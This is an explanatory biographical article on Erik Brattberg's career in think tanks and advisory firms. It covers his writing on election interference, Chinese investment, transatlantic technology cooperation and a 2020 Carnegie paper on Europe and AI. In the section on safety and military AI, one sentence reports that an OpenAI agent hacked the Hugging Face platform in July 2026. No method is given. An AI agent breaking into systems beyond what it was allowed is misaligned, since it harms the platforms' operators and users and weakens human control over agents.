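# Erik Brattberg: career and work on transatlantic technology policy and AI

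## Education and career, from Uppsala to Washington advisory firms

Erik Brattberg is an analyst of European politics and US-European relations. He studied political science in Sweden, worked for research institutes in Stockholm, Brussels and Washington, and moved into advising companies in January 2022. According to *Erik Brattberg*, an undated profile on the website of the London defence institute RUSI, he is managing partner of Brzezinski Global Strategies, a small Washington advisory firm, and a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Europe Center. His main publication on artificial intelligence (AI) is a July 2020 paper on Europe's place in the field, which he wrote with Raluca Csernatoni and Venesa Rugova while he directed the Europe Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

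Carnegie and the Atlantic Council are think tanks, which research public policy and try to inform policymakers. Fellows do much of their writing. A visiting fellow works at the institute for a limited period, while a nonresident fellow writes and speaks under its name but has a main job elsewhere. A strategic advisory firm sells advice on governments, regulation and political risk. Its analysis may be much the same as a think tank's, but a think tank publishes its work, while an advisory firm usually delivers it to clients in private.

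Most of the public information about Brattberg's career comes from biographies on employer and conference websites. Few are dated, and several still list jobs he has left. People tend to supply their own text for such pages, so agreement between two biographies is weak confirmation.

### Uppsala, Stockholm and Brussels

Brattberg earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in political science at Uppsala University, and later a Master of Science in Foreign Service, a professional degree in international affairs, at Georgetown University in Washington. The fullest account of his early career is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's staff biography, *Erik Brattberg*, which is still online with a note that he no longer works there. Neither it nor the other accounts give the years of his degrees.

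Brattberg began his career at Sweden's permanent mission to the United Nations in New York, according to *Erik Brattberg*, an undated biography from Albright Stonebridge Group, a later employer. Carnegie also lists a period at the Folke Bernadotte Academy, the Swedish government agency that trains people for international peace missions and sends them there. The sources don't date either job.

By September 2010, Brattberg was a research associate at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs in Stockholm, where he studied the European Union as a security power. The institute, a non-profit founded in 1938, takes no positions of its own on policy. He and two colleagues there wrote *The EU as a counter-terrorism actor abroad* (Wennerholm, Brattberg and Rhinard, 2010) for the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels. The paper examined what the EU could do against terrorism in five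 countries where security was fragile. It came out just after the anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks, as the EU was setting up its own diplomatic service.

Brattberg and Mark Rhinard returned to the topic in a journal article, *The EU as a global counter-terrorism actor in the making* (2012), which started from a gap between the EU's rhetoric and its actions. After 2001, the EU had declared itself an important player in the fight against terrorism, pushed initiatives at the UN and sent aid to other states. To assess how much of a player it was, they used the concept of "actorness", the EU's capacity to behave as a power in its own right. They built a framework from four sets of variables: context, coherence, capability and consistency. They applied it to evidence on the EU's work at the UN and in individual countries, and concluded that the EU had some way to go before it became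 a full actor in this area. European Sources Online, an index of writing on the EU, lists the article in an issue of *European Security* that reviewed ten years of the EU's counter-terrorism work abroad.

Between those two publications, Brattberg wrote a policy brief on his own during the civil war in Libya. *Opportunities lost, opportunities seized* (Brattberg, 2011), published by the European Policy Centre on 30 June, treated the crisis as a test of the Lisbon Treaty, which had come into force a year and a half earlier. The treaty had given the EU a strengthened High Representative for foreign policy, Catherine Ashton, and a diplomatic corps under her, the European External Action Service, in the hope that the Union would speak with one voice.

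In Brattberg's account, EU leaders took almost a month to arrange an emergency meeting, and France, Britain and Germany then split in the UN Security Council. Ashton and the presidents of the Commission and the European Council each issued a separate statement. Brattberg did not blame Ashton alone. The treaty had added another office alongside the two presidents, and national leaders concerned about domestic politics did not want to defer to it in a crisis. He thought the quarrel was in some respects worse than the one over Iraq in 2003, because people now expected more unity.

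The relief effort went better. The EU and its member states had provided more than €125 million in aid, and the Commission's crisis centre had helped to evacuate about 5,800 EU citizens and coordinated the repatriation of some 31,000 people from other countries. A military mission to protect displaced people was proposed, with a budget of €7.9 million, but never went ahead. Brattberg inferred from this contrast that the EU was settling for the role of a civilian power.

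He thought this was a mistake, or at least a choice that Europe should debate first. The United States was less and less willing to police Europe's surroundings, so NATO might not act in a future crisis, and Europe would need forces it could use without American help. But an EU military mission required the consent of all 27 member states, and not even France and Britain had been able to sustain the Libyan campaign without the United States. He therefore advised governments to send civilian and humanitarian missions where they could not agree on force, and those willing to fight to form coalitions outside the EU. His advice on civilian missions fits poorly with another claim in the European Policy Centre brief, that Washington would no longer accept civilian tools as Europe's share of the burden. Brattberg ended by asking for "muscles and the willingness to use them", but apart from calling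 for more common strategic thinking, he said little about how the EU might get either.

Brattberg was a visiting fellow at the European Policy Centre in the spring of 2011, while he was a research associate in Stockholm, according to the author's note to the brief. He also did research as a consultant for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armed conflict and the arms trade, and for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank with offices in several European capitals. His biographies do not give years for the consulting work.

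### Think tanks in Washington

Brattberg won a grant from the US government's Fulbright exchange programme, but his biographies differ on where he used it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Erik Brattberg*, which dates from his years at Carnegie, and Carnegie's own biography both call him a former "visiting Fulbright fellow" at the Center for Transatlantic Relations, a research centre at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). Biographies from Albright Stonebridge and the centre itself instead link the grant to his degree at Georgetown, and the centre's describes him only as a former visiting fellow. The centre is probably the more reliable source because it hosted him, though one grant may have covered both. Project Syndicate's *Erik Brattberg*, an author page at a service that distributes opinion articles, still lists him at SAIS,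 although he has held several jobs since.

After the SAIS centre, he worked at several Washington institutes, probably holding some of the posts at the same time. He was a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Scowcroft Center, which works on security strategy, and an adjunct (part-time) senior fellow in the Strategy and Statecraft Program of the Center for a New American Security. In 2014, the only year given for any of these posts, he was the Ron Asmus Policy Entrepreneur Fellow at the German Marshall Fund, an American institute that promotes cooperation with Europe. According to the Atlantic Council, he also edited a book with Daniel Hamilton on how Europe and the United States could together protect global supply chains, published by Brookings Institution Press.

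Security remained his field. After he moved to Carnegie, the Center for Transatlantic Relations still listed his expertise as transatlantic relations, European politics, Nordic security and Sweden, but not technology.

Immediately before joining Carnegie, Brattberg was director for special projects and a senior fellow at the McCain Institute for International Leadership, part of Arizona State University. He helped launch its Kissinger Fellowship, though his biographies give no details of his role. The fellowship supports one senior figure in foreign policy or national security at a time while they think about strategy and carry out a project. Evelyn and Lynn de Rothschild and their family foundation set it up in honour of Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. According to the institute's *Kissinger Fellowship Taps Kurt Campbell to Tackle China*, the first fellow, in 2017, was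 George Osborne, formerly Britain's finance minister. Kurt Campbell then took the fellowship to review American strategy toward China.

Brattberg most likely joined Carnegie in 2017 or 2018. If he was at the McCain Institute when Osborne's fellowship began, he is unlikely to have left much before 2017. By 2018 Yalta European Strategy, an annual conference on Ukraine and Europe, was listing him as director of Carnegie's Europe Program. He was also a fellow at Carnegie, so he ran a programme as well as writing for it.

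At Carnegie, his work widened from security to include China, climate and technology. An undated Heinrich Böll Foundation biography from this period, *Erik Brattberg*, already lists European approaches to AI and disinformation among his research interests. He gave evidence to the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee and later to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He had left Carnegie by 20 January 2022, when his next employer announced his arrival and described the directorship there as his most recent post. The gap between the two jobs was presumably short, so he probably left around the turn of the year.

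### Albright Stonebridge Group

Albright Stonebridge Group is a strategic advisory firm with roots in the Clinton administration's foreign policy. According to *Albright Stonebridge Group*, an old Washington Times profile with text from Wikipedia, a 2009 merger formed the firm, and its leaders included former secretary of state Madeleine Albright and former national security adviser Samuel Berger. By 2022 the firm belonged to Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy with ties to the law firm Dentons.

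The firm made Brattberg a senior vice president in its Europe and Eurasia practice. In Albright Stonebridge Group's press release *Dentons Global Advisors-ASG Welcomes Erik Brattberg and Ahmed Khalil* (20 January 2022), the head of that practice, James O'Brien, cited Brattberg's experience and relationships on both sides of the Atlantic, and a "deep knowledge of the European policy and business landscapes" that clients would value. Such praise is standard in these announcements, but it shows that the firm wanted his contacts and his understanding of how European governments and the EU make decisions. Ahmed Khalil, who joined the Middle East practice in the same release, came from industry, where he had held senior management jobs at Lenovo and Toshiba.

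Brattberg had done similar work during his think-tank years, when he consulted for Oxford Analytica, which sells geopolitical analysis, and Spitzberg Partners, an advisory firm.

He was later promoted to associate partner. The date is not public, but the promotion must have come after the Delphi Economic Forum's *Erik Brattberg*, a speaker page for a conference in Greece, which lists him under the title he held when he joined. As an associate partner, he advised clients on policy and regulation in Europe, entering and expanding in European markets, political and economic conditions, and "stakeholder management" (dealings with the officials and groups that can help or hinder a company). DGA Group's *Erik Brattberg*, a later biography from the renamed parent company, lists nearly the same work. None of these biographies names a client or an industry, so it is unclear whether he advised technology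 companies, or anyone on the EU's rules for AI.

Throughout this period he was also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Europe Center. His Atlantic Council biography, from his time as senior vice president, lists EU digital and technology policy among his current topics, along with American policy toward the EU and Europe's relations with China. He was therefore commenting publicly on European technology policy while clients paid his firm for advice on European regulation. Such double roles are common in Washington and are not evidence of bias, but readers of anything he published after January 2022 cannot check whether a client had an interest in the subject. The 2020 AI paper predates these roles.

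In the same period he held unpaid roles, mostly in groups that favour close ties between America and Europe or an active American foreign policy. He sat on the steering committee of the bipartisan Transatlantic Democracy Working Group and on the national board of the World Affairs Councils of America. He also belonged to a transatlantic expert group at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

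### Brzezinski Global Strategies

The DGA Group biography is out of date because Brattberg has moved again. The Sofia Forum's undated speaker page, *Erik Brattberg*, puts his time at Albright Stonebridge in the past tense and lists him as "Managing Partner & Co-Founder" of Brzezinski Global Strategies. It describes the firm as a boutique advisory firm in Washington that concentrates on Central, Eastern and Northern Europe.

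The firm is named after Mark Brzezinski, a lawyer and diplomat whose father, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. He is the firm's president and chief executive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mark F. Brzezinski*, and was US ambassador to Sweden from 2011 to 2015 and to Poland from 2021 to 2024. The firm's regional focus closely matches those two postings, and a Swedish managing partner who has written on Nordic security suits it. Brzezinski is presumably the other founder, although the biographies that describe him as president and chief executive do not call him a founder.

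There is less information on the firm's day-to-day work. UNIMOT's *Mark Brzezinski*, a page from a Polish fuel company, mentions advice to global companies on energy and geopolitical strategy. The European Economic Congress' *Mark Brzezinski*, a 2026 conference page, lists a seat on UNIMOT's strategic advisory board among Brzezinski's posts. Energy was also a large part of the Warsaw embassy's work, where Brzezinski promoted the American companies Westinghouse and Bechtel for Poland's first nuclear power plant. These descriptions don't mention AI or technology regulation.

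No public source gives the date on which Brattberg changed firms. He and Brzezinski most likely started the company after Brzezinski left Warsaw, at the end of 2024 or later, because a serving ambassador could not have been running a private consultancy. The company existed by 12 January 2026, when World Outlook's podcast episode *A Conversation with Ambassador Mark Brzezinski* (2026) introduced Brzezinski as its head. Brattberg therefore most likely moved in 2025. The International Bar Association's *A conversation with… Ambassador Mark Brzezinski* mentions an older company with a similar name, Brzezinski Strategies LLC, which Brzezinski founded before his posting to Poland. Nothing connects Brattberg with that company.

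According to the Sofia Forum page, Brattberg also co-founded a venture-backed cybersecurity start-up, which the page does not name. His profiles at RUSI, the Atlantic Council and Albright Stonebridge do not mention it. For now the claim rests on one speaker biography, though it may well be true and simply newer than the other profiles.

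## How technology entered his work on alliances and China

Brattberg came to technology through his existing work on security and alliances. He wrote about Russian hackers interfering in elections, Chinese companies buying European engineering firms, and allied governments disagreeing about who should build their mobile networks. He began writing about technology policy as a separate subject only later.

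### Dating the biographies

His biographies record part of this change, though most can be dated only from clues in the text. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used one of the two earliest from his Carnegie years for a hearing on 5 April 2018, and Yalta European Strategy used the other for its conference that year. Both describe him as an expert on "European politics and security and transatlantic relations", without mentioning technology.

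The Heinrich Böll Foundation biography repeats that phrase and adds a sentence on his current research that mentions AI and disinformation. It must be later than April 2018, because it mentions his evidence to the commission. In Carnegie's own biography, that sentence mentions "the EU's approach toward technology" instead. Carnegie's version is the one still online, so it is probably the last of the series. The Atlantic Council biography, which mentions EU digital policy, dates from his years at Albright Stonebridge, so it was written in 2022 or later.

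The texts therefore probably mentioned no technology at first, then AI and disinformation, then technology policy in general. The first step is the least certain, because neither of the 2018 texts has a sentence on current research, and technology could have been missing simply because they were short. He was already working on it, since his first long paper on election interference came out seven weeks after the April hearing. He also kept writing about other subjects. The five short pieces he wrote for the news site Axios between March 2018 and June 2019 were about tariffs, migration, Brexit and President Trump's state visit to Britain.

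### Election interference and disinformation

*Russian Election Interference* (Brattberg and Maurer, 2018) came out in May 2018 under two Carnegie programmes, Brattberg's own and the one on technology and international affairs. In it, Brattberg and his colleague Tim Maurer examined how the Netherlands, France, Britain, Germany and Sweden had protected their elections, or planned to, after Russia interfered in the American election of 2016. Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's system and released what they found, while a disinformation campaign was under way. Brattberg and Maurer analysed hacking and "fake news" separately to cover the full range of targets, from party databases and vote-counting software to social media and newspapers.

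Some of the defences they described were deliberately low-tech. Before the March 2017 election, the Dutch government banned electronic vote counting and stopped election officials from using USB sticks and email. France dropped electronic voting for its citizens abroad in the June 2017 legislative elections. A senior security official in the French prime minister's office had invited all the main parties to a briefing with the national cybersecurity agency, and only Marine Le Pen's National Front did not attend. Emmanuel Macron's campaign answered phishing emails with many real and false passwords, to waste the attackers' time and make any leaked material less believable.

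It is hard to know how much these measures achieved. Brattberg and Maurer wrote that the Dutch election might have passed without significant interference because of the preparations or because Russia had made little effort. Moscow had reasons to hold back, because the Netherlands was a major trading partner and nearly 200 Dutch citizens had died when flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine. Germany reported no significant interference either. France is only one case, but it is a better test because attackers hacked Macron's campaign and he still won.

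Their advice was mostly about organisation, and none of their main recommendations concerned AI. They advised governments to treat electoral systems as critical infrastructure and to train parties and local officials to protect themselves. For the 2018 American midterm elections, they wanted states to reconsider electronic voting machines and parties to promise not to use social media bots.

Brattberg kept writing about election interference for at least two more years. A week later, Brattberg and Maurer (2018) wrote about the Swedish case for the BBC in *How Sweden Is Preparing For Russia to Hack its Election*. Brattberg (2019) warned that the European Parliament elections that May could be the next target. In August 2020, before the US presidential election, *European Lessons for Tackling Election Interference* (Brattberg, 2020), written for the Center for a New American Security, set out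 what the United States could learn from Europe's experience.

### Chinese investment

The April 2018 hearing was on China's relations with American allies. In his written *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Brattberg (2018) reported that Chinese direct investment in Europe had grown from under €1 billion in 2008 to €35 billion in 2016. Most of it went to Western Europe, and much of it to companies with specialised technology.

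His main example was KUKA, a German robotics firm that a Chinese buyer acquired in 2016 for $5 billion. China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed at dominance in robotics and other fields, and German business and political leaders worried that such purchases might be meant to extract European know-how and squeeze out Western competitors. They also worried that some of the technology might have military as well as civilian uses. As evidence that investors had more than profit in mind, Brattberg quoted the owner of the carmaker Geely, who said on Chinese television that his stake in Daimler would serve China's "national strategies". Brattberg presented the transfer of technology to the Chinese military through takeovers as a risk, and gave no example of it happening.

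He also connected Chinese investment to politics. Greece, where China had invested in the port of Piraeus, blocked an EU statement on Chinese human rights at the UN in June 2017. Hungary had refused to sign a letter on the reported torture of Chinese lawyers a few months earlier. Even so, Brattberg thought it "a stretch" to claim that China was actively undermining the EU, because China needed the European market and feared the nationalist parties that would gain from a weaker Union.

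The EU was then debating a common system for screening investments, in which governments check foreign takeovers for security risks. More than half of the 28 member states had no such system. Northern countries suspected protectionism, and southern ones needed the investment. Brattberg expected the EU mechanism to be "mainly symbolic" at first, with guidelines for national governments and no binding requirements. By December 2020, he was proposing it as a basis for a coordinated approach with the United States.

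His recommendations to Washington were mainly about how to treat allies. He said the United States should discuss China regularly with the Europeans, share information on Chinese investments, and drop the proposed steel and aluminium tariffs, which would hurt the governments whose help it needed. He also said it should offer Central and Eastern Europe other sources of finance. In this testimony he treated technology as a valuable European asset that a rival could buy. He did not discuss AI or how to regulate technology.

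### The D-10

By 2020 the most contentious technology between the allies was 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. They disagreed in particular over whether to let the Chinese company Huawei build it. In *Forget the G-7, Build the D-10*, published in *Foreign Policy* on 10 June, Brattberg and Judah (2020) proposed that a group of ten democracies take on the problem. The ten were the G7 countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan) plus South Korea, India and Australia. Boris Johnson's government in Britain was already considering the idea, and the Atlantic Council had been promoting such a group for years.

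Brattberg and his co-author Ben Judah wanted the group to help governments and companies develop affordable alternatives to Huawei's 5G equipment. They also wanted it to reduce reliance on China for critical supplies by finding other sources and moving some production elsewhere. They said Britain should hold the first summit in London by early 2021. The EU would attend, and Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland would join when the topic concerned them.

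The article mentions AI only briefly. Brattberg and Judah noted that the United States had joined a G7 group on ethical guidelines for AI, as evidence that the Trump administration could still work with allies on some issues. They did not propose any AI work for the D-10.

The usual objection is that such a group would be hard to run and would deepen the conflict with China. Emma Ashford, a foreign-policy analyst, made this argument a year later in a debate excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *Kroenig and Ashford discuss the G7* (2021). She expected resistance from countries that would lose out, and feared that an alliance of democracies would make the rivalry with Beijing "more ideological and dangerous". Her opponent, Matthew Kroenig, replied that democracies could solve practical problems together, such as setting standards for AI, and that including China would not help.

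Brattberg and Judah had already argued that ten members were few enough for the group to stay coherent. They said it was "not an anti-China alliance" because it would deal only with two weaknesses that all its members recognised. In their view, fixing those weaknesses should even lower tensions later, since governments that depend less on China have less to fear from it.

This is a reasonable defence of a small group with two jobs, but the article goes on to propose a much broader one. If Joe Biden won the presidency, the group would add working groups on climate, security, corruption and human rights, and might in time replace the G7. A group that large would face both of Ashford's problems. The article also ends with the hope of a strategy that will "keep China in check", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the group isn't aimed at China. And Brattberg had told the commission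 two years earlier that few European governments saw China as a strategic adversary, so agreement on 5G might not have extended to much else.

### The Trade and Technology Council

In December 2020, Carnegie and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, jointly published *Reinventing Transatlantic Relations on Climate, Democracy, and Technology* (Brattberg 2020), with Brattberg as sole author. The paper drew on three private workshops that the two organizations had held for American and European officials and experts that September, though Brattberg stated that the views were his own. The workshops may be among the Carnegie initiatives on China, technology and climate that Albright Stonebridge later credited him with leading. On 7 January 2021, the foundation's Washington office published the paper's recommendations on transatlantic technology cooperation as a separate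 list, without an author's name.

Here technology policy has become a separate subject, alongside climate and democracy. Brattberg argued that cooperation in all three had fallen short under Trump and that progress on them could rebuild the trust needed to address harder questions. His first technology proposal was an EU-US Trade and Technology Council, an idea he credited to Phil Hogan, a former EU trade commissioner. The president of the European Commission and the US vice president would chair it, and senior officials and industry representatives would take part. It would agree on digital principles, align new regulation and antitrust law, and develop standards for emerging technologies.

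Brattberg also wanted a new legal basis for sending personal data across the Atlantic, because the EU's top court had struck down the old one, and he thought the United States should learn from Europe's privacy law. He said European governments should hold off on new digital taxes while talks continued, and Washington should not answer such taxes with punitive tariffs. He called for coordinated export controls on semiconductors and a joint AI strategy with its own working group. The D-10 was now only one option for the two sides to discuss, alongside a similar format, the T-12.

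The council was created, but there is no sign that Brattberg's paper was the reason. The Commission had proposed it in mid-2020, according to *Advancing European Internal and External Digital Sovereignty* (2022), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP. The Trump administration ignored the invitation, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Biden accepted it, and the two sides launched the council at a summit in June 2021. It first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021, with ten working groups. EU commissioners and American cabinet secretaries led the meetings, one level below what Brattberg had suggested.

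The Trade and Technology Council met six times, most recently in April 2024. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), judged its successes limited. These included a plan for developing 6G networks, shared AI terminology, an early-warning system for semiconductor shortages and a common method for analysing foreign disinformation. The results fit Brattberg's advice to start with "small and medium-sized issues" better than they fit the ambitious mandate he had proposed. The council did very little on trade. The EU had wanted better access to the American market, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, but PISM found that the meetings rarely dealt with trade.

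PISM predicted in March 2025 that the second Trump administration would let the council lapse without formally abolishing it. This has most likely happened. There is no sign of a meeting since April 2024, and relations have worsened. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, dates the turning point for European officials to the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026. He found the two sides moving closer on the substance of AI governance and children's online safety, but too distrustful to cooperate openly even where they agreed. In November, Euronews reported trouble for a newer American initiative in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

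Cooperation still has supporters. *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* (Blockmans, 2026), written for an Estonian security institute, calls for joint work on AI safety, semiconductors, cybersecurity and research, much of which was on Brattberg's list. Blockmans differs from him mainly in wanting cooperation that does not depend on the two sides aligning their rules, as Brattberg hoped in 2020 they would.

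### Public comments since 2022

Brattberg appears to have published little or nothing on technology under his own name since he joined Albright Stonebridge in January 2022. No quoted comments on the subject have turned up from his time there or at his later firm, Brzezinski Global Strategies. Some articles or comments may exist in places that are hard to search. He probably kept following the subject for clients or at private events, given the interests listed in his Atlantic Council biography. His newer Sofia Forum biography, from his time at Brzezinski, does not mention technology policy.

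## The 2020 paper on Europe's place in AI

The Carnegie Endowment published *Europe and AI: Leading, Lagging Behind, or Carving Its Own Way?* on 9 July 2020. Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova did not say who drafted which part, so the paper's views belong to all three. They reviewed government strategies, EU documents and published statistics, and collected no data of their own.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published a white paper that February with options for regulating AI. Public consultation on it closed on 31 May. No draft law existed yet, so Brattberg and his co-authors were judging plans.

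### Europe's position in 2020

Brattberg and colleagues thought Europe was "punching far below its weight". It had excellent researchers and strong industry, but less money and fewer large technology companies than the United States or China. These were their main figures, some of them already four years old:

| Measure | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups (2018 study) | 769 (22% of world total) | 1,393 (40%) | 383 (11%) |
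| AI investment in 2016 | €2.4–3.2 billion | €12.1–18.6 billion (North America) | €6.5–9.7 billion (Asia) |
| Start-ups worth over $1 billion | 33 (EU only) | 151 | 83 |
| Private spending on research and innovation, as a share of GDP | 1.3% (EU only) | 2% | 1.6% |

Europe had twice as many AI start-ups as China, but they were spread over many countries. Britain ranked fourth in the world, France seventh, Germany eighth and Sweden tenth. Brattberg and his two co-authors took this as a sign that Europe could compete if it worked as one market.

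The start-up count is less reliable than it looks. It puts 769 start-ups in all of Europe, including Britain, but elsewhere Brattberg and his co-authors credited London alone with 1,000 AI companies. Part of the difference may be that "companies" includes older firms. The London figure may also cover the whole country, since its source is titled "AI in UK Industry Landscape 2018". They warned that analysts define AI differently, but only when discussing investment. Their own definition, from a Stanford University panel, was "that activity devoted to making machines intelligent", which is too broad to settle which firms to count. These problems could erase China's lead over Israel, 383 start-ups to 362, but America's lead is large enough to survive them.

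The 2020 paper quotes the white paper's comparison of €3.2 billion of investment in Europe with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. These figures are the top of Europe's range and the bottom of the other two, so they show the smallest gap the ranges allow, with North America investing a little under four times as much as Europe. At the opposite ends of the ranges, North America invested almost eight times as much.

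The EU's average innovation score passed that of the United States for the first time in 2019. European companies were also ahead in robotic process automation, software that does routine office tasks. But China already published as many AI papers a year as Europe, and foreign companies had bought successful European firms such as Skype and Shazam.

The three also compared the AI strategies of seven countries. France had promised €1.5 billion by 2022 and set out detailed steps. Germany planned to spend about €500 million a year until 2025, but had not worked out how to divide it among its twelve priorities. Britain's plan had no clear timeline for its investments, and Sweden's lacked specific policies. Smaller countries had narrower aims. Finland wanted to teach the basics of AI to 1% of its people, about 55,000, and Estonia wanted at least 50 uses of AI in government by the end of 2020.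 The governments had mostly written these plans without consulting one another. They barely agreed on what AI was, and some set no measurable goals. The three doubted that the plans formed a European approach.

### The argument for rules and scale

The argument depends on several terms from EU policy. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which happens because firms that want access to its market also adopt them elsewhere. Brattberg and his two co-authors took the phrase from a book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, and their example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Trustworthy AI is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. It comes from guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019, with seven requirements such as human oversight, transparency and accountability.

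Digital sovereignty is Europe's ability to make its own choices about digital technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The digital single market is the EU's project to remove national barriers to digital trade, services and data. By February 2019 the EU institutions had agreed on 28 of the 30 laws planned for it, but barriers to moving data across borders remained.

The first premise is that Europe is strong in AI research and regulation but weak in scale and capital. The second is that regulation can give European firms a commercial advantage. If European AI meets high ethical standards, customers may come to trust it and prefer it to American or Chinese products. If other countries then copy the EU's rules, European firms will already comply with them. Brattberg and his colleagues presented much of this as the European Commission's reasoning, but they largely accepted it and called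 the EU's ethical focus "a major asset".

The third premise is that rules alone will not make Europe a leader in AI, which also needs investment, skilled people, data and computing power. No member state could provide enough of these by itself. The three concluded that the EU had to complete its single market and that governments should pool their efforts. A complete single market would give companies more customers and attract investors.

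The second premise is the weakest. The GDPR had influenced laws and companies abroad, but Brattberg and his two co-authors gave no evidence that it had helped European firms sell more. The Brussels effect could even erase European firms' advantage, because American companies that adopt EU rules to stay in the European market would meet the same standards. The case for scale is stronger and does not depend on the case for rules. But as the three noted in passing, France, Germany and others had supported national technology champions for decades, "usually with little impact".

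### Self-regulation and data protection

The three doubted that companies would regulate themselves. The expert group's guidelines were not binding, and the three thought experience with privacy suggested that self-regulation would fail. They wanted companies and public bodies that use AI to be legally accountable, so that people could understand and challenge decisions. But later in the Carnegie Endowment paper, they advised the EU to "tread lightly" on low-risk uses, where it might be better to let companies regulate themselves.

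Sorting AI uses by risk removes most of this conflict, because people need a way to challenge a refused loan much more than a bad film recommendation. But it requires a clear line between high and low risk, and Brattberg and his coauthors complained that the white paper did not define high-risk AI clearly. Without that line, a company could call its own product low-risk and avoid the rules.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, has since set many of the limits on how AI can be used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk. The law bans practices such as social scoring and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, and the rest have no specific duties.

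General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not fit this scheme well. The same model can write a recipe or help with a cyberattack, so regulators can't rank it by its use. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added one that regulates them by capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. Brattberg and his co-authors, writing more than two years before ChatGPT, had not considered this problem. Self-regulation also persists. In November 2026, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter to EU leaders which complained that the most demanding duties depend on what AI companies declare about themselves.

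The other tension concerns the GDPR. The three wrote that it could become a "unique comparative advantage" by building trust, depending on how authorities interpreted and enforced it. They also warned that its restrictions on using personal data could leave European firms with less data to train AI and slow AI adoption.

Both claims can be true, because trust affects demand for AI and access to data affects supply. The paper doesn't estimate which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs by industry. Factory robots are trained mostly on machine data, which the GDPR hardly affects, while consumer apps depend on personal data. Because Europe is strong in manufacturing, the GDPR's restrictions harm it less than they would harm an economy built on consumer apps.

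Csernatoni (2025) returned to the question in *The EU's AI Power Play* and thought fears about the GDPR might be overstated. She argued that strict rules encourage people to share better data and push firms towards privacy-preserving methods. One such method, federated learning, trains a model on data that stays where it is, for example on people's phones. Her argument is plausible, but she did not measure the effect either.

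### Recommendations

Most of the eleven recommendations follow from the case for scale. The three authors wanted the EU to complete the single market, align national strategies, improve funding for research and start-ups, and concentrate on fields where Europe could lead, such as robotics and low-power electronics. To keep Britain close after Brexit, they suggested letting British universities join EU research programmes, as Israeli universities did. They also wanted governments to treat AI as a critical sector when screening foreign takeovers. Brattberg had already raised concerns about Chinese buyers in his 2018 testimony to a US commission.

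They were cautious about digital sovereignty, writing that only the United States or China could hope to develop AI entirely alone and that Europe had too few large technology companies to cut itself off from global supply chains. They argued that Europe should build up its own capacity but stay open to foreign investment, data and partners.

Their main foreign-policy recommendation was therefore that the EU should work with Washington and other democracies on common, or at least compatible, principles for AI. Some Europeans instead wanted a "third way" between the United States and China on digital policy. Brattberg and his colleagues proposed a transatlantic working group of officials, companies and civil-society organisations, possibly with Japan, to develop standards and ethical guidelines. The EU and the United States would also try to settle their disputes over privacy, digital taxes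 and tariffs, and promote a transatlantic market for AI. Brattberg proposed an AI working group again that December, in the paper that also called for a Trade and Technology Council.

The United States and Europe had some common ground. The United States supported the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and in January 2020 the White House had published ten principles of its own. Their stated goals included both trustworthy AI and limiting regulation, and the Trump administration had warned Europeans against regulating too much. The two sides used similar words for different aims, which a working group could not easily have fixed. The three expected a Democratic administration to be more interested.

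### Safety and military AI

The paper devotes little space to the safety of AI systems. The risks it covers are mostly social, such as biased algorithms, state surveillance, and job losses that could strengthen populist parties. Brattberg and his two co-authors warned only in the last recommendation of "a race to the bottom in terms of AI safety" if companies and countries neglected ethics and reliability to be first. They did not explain how to prevent it. They also found talk of an AI arms race too simplistic and thought such talk could make the competition worse.

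In the same recommendation, the three urged Europe to compete in military AI, which the white paper had left out. They worried that if only the United States and China invested heavily, European forces would become less secure and less able to operate with American ones. Despite "major ethical drawbacks", they wanted Europe to stay competitive, with money from the European Defence Fund and a military doctrine for AI. They proposed no limits on AI weapons and did not discuss whether another competitor would add to the pressure to be first, the danger they had just described.

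Their concern about safety looks better founded in 2026. In July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, according to a *Financial Times* article that Uuk summarised, EU officials were making the same argument as the 2020 paper, warning that fierce competition was leading to the release of powerful models without enough safety testing. The July incident does not prove that competition was to blame.

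Europe has also become more active in military AI. Csernatoni described a partnership between Helsing, a German defence company whose software helps to guide drones in Ukraine, and Mistral, a French developer of AI models. The two companies are working on AI for battlefield decisions. Like the white paper before it, the AI Act does not cover military uses.

### The AI Act and its enforcement

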